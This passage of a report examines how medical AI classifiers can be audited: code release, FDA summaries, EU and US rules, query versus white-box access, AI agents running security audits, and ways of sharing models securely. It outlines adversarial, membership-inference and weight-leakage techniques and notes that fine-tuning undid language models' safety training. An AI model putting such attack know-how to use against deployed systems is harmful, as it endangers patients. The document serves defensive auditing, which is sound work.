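Patents are an odd reason for secrecy, since a patent protects an invention in exchange for a public description of it. A company might still worry that its patents don't cover everything in its code, or that it would never find out if a competitor copied the code.

Median released more than Google had. Anyone can download its evaluation code and the model's predictions, and the images from the American trial are available to researchers. Outsiders can therefore recompute the published figures or try a different cut-off. Haibe-Kains and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to do this when patient data had to stay private.

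They can't run the model on new scans, however, which could help explain one of the paper's results. In the separate group, the AUC was 0.969 for American patients but only 0.874 for Europeans. Bodard and colleagues attribute the difference to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition that all the European patients had. But 72% of the European scans came from GE machines, compared with 8% of the American ones. To find out whether the disease or the scanner was responsible, a hospital with only query access could run the model on GE scans of people with healthy lungs.

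The paper's comparisons with other lung models show how outside testing depends on what a model's maker releases. Sybil's developers had published a working model, so Bodard and colleagues ran it themselves on 2,065 of the trial's patients and got an AUC of 0.94. Another system, nnDetection, came with training code, so they retrained it on their own data. For a Google model from 2019, they had only Google's published predictions, so they could test it only on patients those predictions covered. They chose test patients to overlap with Google's and calculated an AUC of 0.962.

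Ataraxis AI, a New York company, offers controlled access to its model for predicting whether drug treatment before surgery will eliminate a patient's breast cancer. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (Park, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.79 for the model across 1,412 patients from nine groups. The code is proprietary, but academics can ask for the model and parts of the code for non-commercial research. The company considers each request individually, taking privacy, intellectual property and commercial interests into account.

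A researcher who got the model could rerun it on the three of the nine groups whose data are in public repositories. But the company decides who gets the model and may refuse for commercial reasons, and a researcher who expects to find faults is a commercial risk. The offer doesn't cover hospitals deciding what to buy, or journalists.

The Ataraxis paper also provides evidence that written descriptions are often not enough to reproduce a method. To compare their model with four older methods that estimate how many immune cells are in a tumour, Park and colleagues ran one using its developers' released models and rebuilt the other three from their published definitions. When they checked the rebuilt versions on a public dataset, only one of the three matched its published results. It isn't clear whether the descriptions, the rebuilt versions or the original results were at fault, which is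 the kind of uncertainty Haibe-Kains and colleagues had complained about.

Neither company's statement mentions adversarial examples, so neither gives stopping people from fooling its product as a reason for withholding code. Two papers are too few to show how common each reason is.

### What FDA summaries leave out

Many products never appear in a detailed paper, and the main public source on them is often the summary that the FDA posts when it clears a device. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, collected 1,105 summaries of AI devices cleared between 2021 and 2025. They looked for evidence on six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in health care. A program searched the files for words such as "bias" and "traceability", and seven researchers then judged whether the text around each word contained real evidence.

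The paper's main figures cover only 519 of the 1,105 files, because the researchers excluded the other 586 for containing no relevant evidence. They found no evidence on any principle in 128 of the 519, or 24.7%, but this percentage leaves out most of the files without evidence. Including the excluded files raises the total to 714 of 1,105, or 64.6%. The table recalculates the other results in the same way.

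| Principle | Examples of what counted as evidence | Files | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Tests with noisy or missing data | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Validation at several institutions | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Tests with users, feedback from clinicians | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results for separate groups of patients | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
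| Traceability | Origin of data and model, logs, continuous evaluation | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Highlighted regions of an image | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

The recalculated shares could be somewhat too low because a summary can describe tests at three hospitals without using any of the search words. Salih and colleagues also reviewed files without those words by hand, but they may have missed some such cases.

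Even the positive results don't always give an outsider much information. The evidence of traceability was typically a reference to technical records, version control or audit documents, so a file could get credit for mentioning a document that the public can't read. The evidence of robustness was mostly about whether a device gives the same result twice, which is useful to know but is little evidence of resistance to deliberate attack.

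The share of the analysed files with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Later files were no more likely than earlier ones to cover at least three principles.

A company may have run tests that its public summary leaves out. For example, it may have measured accuracy separately for men and women and given the results to the FDA in confidence. Salih and colleagues acknowledge this, and their figures measure what outsiders can check rather than how good the devices are. Still, unpublished results are of little help to a hospital choosing between two products.

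Much of the missing information would have no obvious use for an attacker. Salih and colleagues cite an earlier review of 692 devices in which only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in their validation data, and 81.6% did not report those people's ages. Even Bortsova and colleagues, who recommend hiding details of the training data, want makers to describe their test data.

### What the rules require makers to publish

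US rules require much less than the six principles. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The public summary must describe the device and its intended use, compare it with the older product and discuss the tests the company relied on. It doesn't have to describe the training data or give results by patient group. Instead of a summary, a company can file a statement promising to send its safety and effectiveness information, except trade secrets and confidential commercial information, to anyone who asks in writing.

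The FDA also regulates labelling, which includes the instructions that come with a device. In draft guidance from January 2025, it suggested that makers of AI devices include a model card, which is a short standard description of the model and its data, performance and limits. FDA guidance is a recommendation, so a company can meet the legal requirements in another way.

Salih and colleagues compare their six principles with three official frameworks, but none of these requires a company to put the information in an FDA summary. One is a set of non-binding guiding principles from the American, Canadian and British regulators, another is the EU's AI Act, and the third is a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

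A separate US rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records, such as Epic's sepsis model. The health department's office for health IT finalised it in December 2023. From January 2025, the rule required developers of certified record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including its inputs, how the developer had validated it and whether anyone had tested it on outside data. This information was for customers, and the public got only a summary of how the developer managed risks.

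In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the model card requirement as part of a broad cut to its rules for health record software. Hospitals would then have to negotiate for the information in their contracts, which is easier for a large university hospital than for a small rural one. Security is a weak argument for the change, because the rule never required developers to hand over weights or code.

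The EU's AI Act creates a public register of high-risk AI systems, but most medical AI doesn't have to appear in it. The register is for systems on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. An ordinary diagnostic classifier counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside certification, not because it is on that list. The Act also requires makers to keep technical documentation, which they have to show to the authorities but not to the public.

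Registration in EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database, became compulsory on 28 May 2026, with extra time for products already on sale. An entry identifies the manufacturer, the device and its risk class. Manufacturers have to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, and most diagnostic software is in a lower one. A hospital can use the database to confirm who makes a classifier and what its risk class is, but usually can't find out how many patients the manufacturer tested it on.

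## Studies of auditor access: what internals add and how to share them safely

Public files omit so much that anyone who wants to examine a classifier closely has to get access from its maker. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, even if the system's users will only query it. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model, but that auditors often don't need full access to everything behind it.

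### What an auditor can miss with queries alone

A recording of 15,000 voltages can take so many forms that a tester could try only a tiny share of them. An auditor can show that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but as Casper and colleagues point out, no finite number of queries can rule out other faults without further assumptions.

Queries can also give false reassurance. A model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a company that knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the fault. An outside tester who can only send queries also can't examine the parts of a product separately. If a heart monitor returns "inconclusive", for example, the tester can't tell whether the classifier's confidence was too low or a filter rejected the recording first.

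An auditor who has the weights can run gradient attacks, which usually find weaknesses faster than a search by queries. The auditor can also look for information inside the model. For example, to study whether an ECG network treats men and women differently, the auditor can train a small classifier, called a probe, to guess each patient's sex from the network's activations. If the probe does no better than chance, the network probably isn't using the patient's sex, though a more powerful probe might still detect it. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Casper and colleagues describe such methods as imperfect and still under development.

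They also want auditors to be able to fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on new examples. This can reveal abilities that the developer tried to remove. In some language models, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training.

Development records can reveal shortcuts, such as training on an unrepresentative group of people, and the company's own test results show auditors which questions it has already examined. The records also help auditors trace a fault to a decision someone made. Casper and colleagues think developers would take fewer risks if they knew an auditor would read the records.

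### How much of the evidence comes from medicine

Most of Casper and colleagues' examples involve language models or general image models. Experiments on clinical systems support some of their claims better than others.

The claim about attacks has good support. When Malik and colleagues attacked networks that outline organs in CT scans, projected gradient descent severely degraded the outlines if it used the target's weights, but had almost no effect otherwise. An auditor using this attack with only a surrogate model would have reported that the networks were almost immune, although another attack severely degraded the outlines without the weights. Similarly, Koga and Takemoto found it hard to make sick patients look healthy without the weights, whereas white-box attacks usually succeeded.

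A company could fairly argue that black-box tests, which are run without the weights, are realistic at the time of testing, since real attackers won't have the weights either. But the results depend on how good the auditor's attack is, and attacks improve, as the work of Shang and colleagues on X-ray systems shows. A white-box test comes closer to measuring the worst case, so a better attack or a leak of the weights is less likely to make its results out of date.

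Evidence from medicine also suggests that development records are valuable. A reader could have spotted from Epic's list of inputs that its sepsis model used antibiotic orders. Researchers found that test data had leaked into the training of models that predict premature birth.

Of these arguments, the one about fine-tuning applies least well to clinical classifiers. A classifier that can only choose between five heart rhythms cannot produce dangerous instructions, so fine-tuning tests matter more for medical chatbots. Probes could be useful for clinical classifiers, but the evidence for them comes from other kinds of model.

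### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture and the finished model. Only the finished model provides direct evidence of how the product behaves, though they accept that each kind of access can expose problems. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's ranking system gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional content. An audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify that choice earlier.

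Queries also let an auditor run the same test on every product and repeat it after an update, even if the company has changed the architecture. The auditor doesn't need to know much about machine learning, and the company reveals less of its technology. Cen and Alur add that a program, unlike a hiring manager under investigation, can't misreport how it makes decisions. That holds only if the company submits the version it sells, and Cen and Alur list manipulation by developers as an unsolved problem for auditors.

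To decide when an auditor needs more than queries, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. They write a requirement as a function g of the model f, so that the model complies if

g(f) ≤ 0

For a rule that an ECG classifier must detect at least 90% of atrial fibrillation, g(f) is 0.90 minus the sensitivity. The auditor then has to choose whether to presume that the product complies. Weak evidence favours the company if the auditor presumes compliance and counts against it otherwise.

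The table shows how much this matters, using made-up products and a 5% limit on wrongly rejecting the presumption.

| Who has to prove the case | With 50 AF patients | With 500 AF patients |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor: chance of catching a product with 85% sensitivity | 21% | 96% |
| Company: chance that a product with 95% sensitivity passes | 28% | Over 99% |

If the auditor has to prove that a product fails, a company with a poor product benefits from handing over few patients' records. If the company has to prove that its product works, it has a reason to supply 500 patients' records rather than 50, because even a good product will probably fail a test on only 50. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights in either case.

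Other requirements are harder to check this way, such as a rule that no change smaller than ε may alter the label. In that case g depends on the worst result over every permitted change, which a sample of queries can easily miss. An auditor with gradients can search for that worst case more directly. The two papers are therefore more compatible than one would expect from their titles. An auditor can establish whether a product is accurate by querying it on enough patients, but should have the weights when testing a claim that it resists attack.

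When an auditor can't get more access, Cen and Alur would accept a query-only audit as informative for many purposes. Casper and colleagues, however, worry that a weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades regulators or customers to trust a faulty system, so they want auditors to publish what access they had and which methods they used.

### AI agents as clinical security auditors

Few hospitals employ anyone who can attack a classifier, so cheap automated auditors would be useful. Eniolade (2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out a written security audit in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*. Each agent received a model file, a patient dataset and instructions, and had up to 40 turns to write the code, run the tests and submit a report.

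The task had six variants, built from two datasets and three types of model. One dataset described breast tumour samples from 569 patients, and the other covered about 70,000 intensive care records and was used to predict death in hospital. The models were a logistic regression with no defences, a collection of decision trees with adjusted probabilities, and another tree-based model trained on adversarial examples.

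The agents had to measure four things:

- how far the AUC fell under a gradient-sign attack
- how often an attacker could tell whether a record was in the training data
- how well the predicted risks matched the actual outcomes (for example, whether about 70% of patients with a predicted risk of 70% died)
- how many small steps towards a patient of the other class it took to change the label

They then combined the results into a score out of 100, weighting the gradient attack at 35%, membership inference at 25% and the other two at 20% each.

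Three agents attempted each variant three times, for a total of 54 runs.

| Agent | Fully correct runs | Total cost | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 | $0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 | $0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 | $1.50 |

GPT-4o stopped without submitting a report in five of its seven failed runs. In the other two, it submitted an empty file and made an arithmetic error, reporting a score of 35 instead of 57. Newer models have since overtaken all three agents, so GPT-4o's failures are poor evidence of what agents can do now.

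The success of the other two shows that the agents could carry out a known audit, which is useful, but not that they could find a weakness nobody had thought to look for. The instructions included the scoring formula and a step-by-step outline of each attack, and a run counted as correct if its numbers were close to the reference answers. The result is also limited because the models were much simpler than the neural networks that read ECGs and scans.

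Although the agents had the model files, none of the four measures required the weights. Checking the predicted risks and counting the steps required only the model's outputs and the patient records. Membership inference also required knowing which records were in the training data. The gradient attack used a surrogate, a logistic regression fitted to 30% of the training data, because decision-tree models have no usable gradients. An agent with query access, output scores and the training data could have done the same audit, so the experiment doesn't test what white-box access adds.

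The surrogate also makes the best results hard to interpret. The model trained on adversarial examples got a perfect score against the gradient attack on both datasets. Eniolade acknowledges that the model may have been robust, or the surrogate may have resembled it so little that the attack was just noise.

The combined score needs similar caution, and a hospital would learn more from the four separate results it combines. On the breast tumour data, the gradient attack reduced the logistic regression's AUC from almost 1 to almost 0, but the model scored 57 out of 100 because it did well on other measures. The weights in the formula come from an earlier preprint by Eniolade, and nobody has independently validated them.

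An agent that can run four attacks for an auditor for less than a dollar can do the same for a fraudster who has similar access. Makers can no longer count on attackers lacking the skill to write the code, which makes it more important to find the weaknesses before attackers do.

### Ways to give access without publishing

A company can let an auditor test a model without giving away a copy. The table compares five ways to do this. Its cost entries are rough judgements about who would bear most of the expense.

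| Method | What the auditor sees | What can still leak | Who bears most of the cost | Use in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review at the company's offices | Possibly everything, including staff and records | What the auditor remembers | The company, plus the auditor's travel | Regulators inspect factories; published reviews of classifier weights are hard to find |
| Secure computing environment | The results of agreed programs | Anything those results reveal, or more if the hardware is flawed | Whoever runs the computers | Common for patient data, less so for protecting models |
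| Sending the model to hospitals | Its outputs or accuracy on local patients | The model, if the hospital can open the file | Hospitals for running it, the company for packaging it | Yes |
| Remote white-box queries | The results of tests that use gradients or activations | The weights, if the answers are too detailed | The company | No established example for clinical classifiers |
| Cryptographic proof | A result and proof of how the company obtained it | Very little beyond the result | The company | Apparently still experimental |

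On-site review gives an auditor the most freedom but is expensive. Other fields accept that cost. Casper and colleagues give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list precautions such as document rooms, escorts, access logs and temporary accounts that expire automatically. An auditor who works for several companies might still carry one company's methods to another, but Casper and colleagues think the companies' own employees may pose a greater risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

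A secure computing environment can protect both the company's model and the hospital's patient scans. In one version, the processor keeps them encrypted in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read them. Before either side sends anything, the chip provides a signed digest of the program it will run. The company and the hospital check that the digest matches the program they agreed on, then send their encrypted files and receive only the results. In the English eye-screening study, vendors had to trust the hospital not to open their containers, and a system like this would reduce the need for that trust. Charnock and colleagues note that current systems still require all parties to be online at the same time.

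MedPerf, an open platform for testing medical AI, sends models to the hospitals that hold the data. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) describes each test as a set of containers that prepare the data, run reference models and calculate the results. Hospitals run the containers locally, so patients' records stay on site. An administrator has to approve each test, and hospital staff have to run it. Auditors can't explore the data themselves, which makes it hard to follow up a surprising result. If a model does badly at one hospital, for example, the auditor may need the staff there to check whether an unusual scanner is responsible.

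Remote white-box access lets an auditor use the weights without receiving them. The auditor sends a test program to the company's server, which runs it on the model and returns the result. The difficulty is deciding how much detail to return. The made-up ECG classifier calculates its total as

s = Σᵢ wᵢ · xᵢ

where xᵢ is a voltage and wᵢ is its weight. The slope of s with respect to xᵢ is simply wᵢ, so a single reply containing the raw gradient would reveal all 15,000 weights. Returning the altered recording would reveal the sign of every weight, which is enough for the gradient attack. The server could instead report that the attack changed the label of 620 recordings out of 1,000. Neural networks don't give themselves away so easily, but Casper and colleagues warn that some kinds of internal information could let someone reconstruct their weights too.

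They describe a way around part of this problem. The company gives the auditor a mock model and mock data to experiment with freely, and the auditor then submits the finished test to be run on the real model and data. They also suggest a procedure for resolving disputes when a company considers a request too revealing.

A simpler kind of remote testing already exists for medical language models. *MedBench v4* (2025) describes a platform that sends random test questions to a company's model, keeps the correct answers on its own server, fixes the version under test, and limits the number of submissions. The company still receives the questions and could train a later model on them, so the platform changes the selection over time. A hospital testing a classifier this way would have to send patients' scans to the company, a much more serious disclosure than test questions.

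A company can use a cryptographic proof to show that it ran an auditor's test honestly while keeping the model's weights secret. It first publishes a digest of the weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the auditor's test cases and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the answers came from the model with that digest. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. The auditor still has to choose a good test and check that hospitals receive the same model. Charnock and colleagues think these proofs need to become more efficient for large computations. A small ECG classifier would be a more realistic candidate than a large language model.

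### What regulators can see in confidence

The FDA receives much more information than it publishes. Its cybersecurity guidance recommends that makers submit an analysis of possible attacks, a list of software components and the results of security tests. Its draft guidance on AI devices recommends describing the model, its training data and its performance for different groups of patients. The agency can read this without disclosing trade secrets. But neither document recommends that makers routinely submit the model's weights, and reviewers mostly assess the makers' own test reports instead of running the model.

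The FDA can do less once a product is on sale. Section 522 of the main US medical device law lets it order a manufacturer to collect data on some devices, but Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* reports that the agency has called this authority limited and lacks the resources to expand such monitoring much.

Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes that hospitals periodically rerun the manufacturer's original test cases on devices that adapt to new data. This could be done without hospitals seeing the code or manufacturers seeing patients' records. Rerunning the cases would catch a device that had become worse on them, but not one that had always done badly on patients unlike those in the original test. The institute would also allow tests with hospitals' own data and would pool results from several health systems, which should help with that problem.

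European authorities have broader powers on paper. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, market surveillance authorities can inspect the technical documentation and the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The organisations that certify medical devices can ask for access to the trained model under similar conditions. Both must protect trade secrets.

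Having auditors read source code only as a last resort is a compromise between companies and their critics. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is often right about checking accuracy, but it doesn't hold for finding out why a system fails.

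In 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties on which these powers depend. The new deadlines are December 2027 for high-risk systems on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses and August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The second group includes most diagnostic classifiers, whose makers previously had until August 2027.

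Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mainly delayed the AI Act and left its excessive demands in place. Wery (2026) explains in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* that the reform also aims to remove double regulation. This could matter a great deal to companies already subject to medical device law. That law still applies during the delay and requires a technical file that certifiers and authorities can inspect, but it contains no equally detailed rules about AI training data.

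### Whether a regulator can replace an independent auditor

Regulators can refuse to let a company sell its product, whereas an auditor without legal powers has to accept whatever access the company offers. But a regulator's confidential access does little for a hospital that can't see the findings. Regulators also decide whether a product is acceptable, while a hospital may need to know which of several products would work best on its patients.

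A hospital still needs a comparative test before it buys an approved algorithm. The eye-screening algorithms in the American comparison were all approved or in clinical use somewhere, yet their sensitivity varied widely.

When something goes wrong, regulators also cannot always find out what happened. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) compares what different investigators can learn about the same incident. The company that built the model has its weights and training data, the organisation using it has the logs, and an outside regulator typically has only the inputs and outputs.

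Suppose a chest X-ray classifier starts missing pneumonia. The maker can compare the weights before and after the latest update. The hospital can check its stored images for tampering and run them again. A regulator who can only query the current version may not be testing the one that failed, because the maker may have updated it since. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider it an unsolved problem for outside investigators to prove which version produced an output. A partial remedy that would not help an attacker is for the hospital to store a digest of the model with every result and for the maker to keep old versions.

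### Auditors inside the company

In September 2026 two developers of large general-purpose models, Anthropic and OpenAI, committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues note that even when companies invite evaluators in, the terms can restrict what the evaluators report.

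This is a useful precedent for medicine because it separates what auditors may see from what they may publish. A maker of ECG classifiers could let an auditor use the weights and then remove from the report any technical details that would help an attacker. Their contract could prevent the maker from removing the product's name, its accuracy or the groups of patients for whom it works badly. Without such a clause, the maker might cite security to hide embarrassing results.

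Deep access doesn't make an auditor independent. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing have already threatened the independence of the new evaluations, and that developers still largely control who does the testing, what they test and who pays. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Medical devices have a similar problem, because European manufacturers choose and pay the organisations that certify their devices, although public authorities supervise those organisations.

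Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit. But they think auditors can't yet reach the levels of assurance needed to rule out serious deception by a company. Even an auditor working in the company's offices may see only the records the company chooses to show.

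Several US states have begun to regulate independent evaluators, but the new laws do little for clinical classifiers. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law from September 2026 that lets organisations become officially designated evaluators but doesn't require any company to use them. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but only for large developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five evaluators.

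Even without such laws, a health service can commission an audit before buying a classifier and make access a condition of the sale, as long as enough makers want its business. The auditor then works for the buyer, who has good reason to want any faults found. Small hospitals have less bargaining power and would probably have to share the cost of an audit or rely on one that a larger health service publishes.
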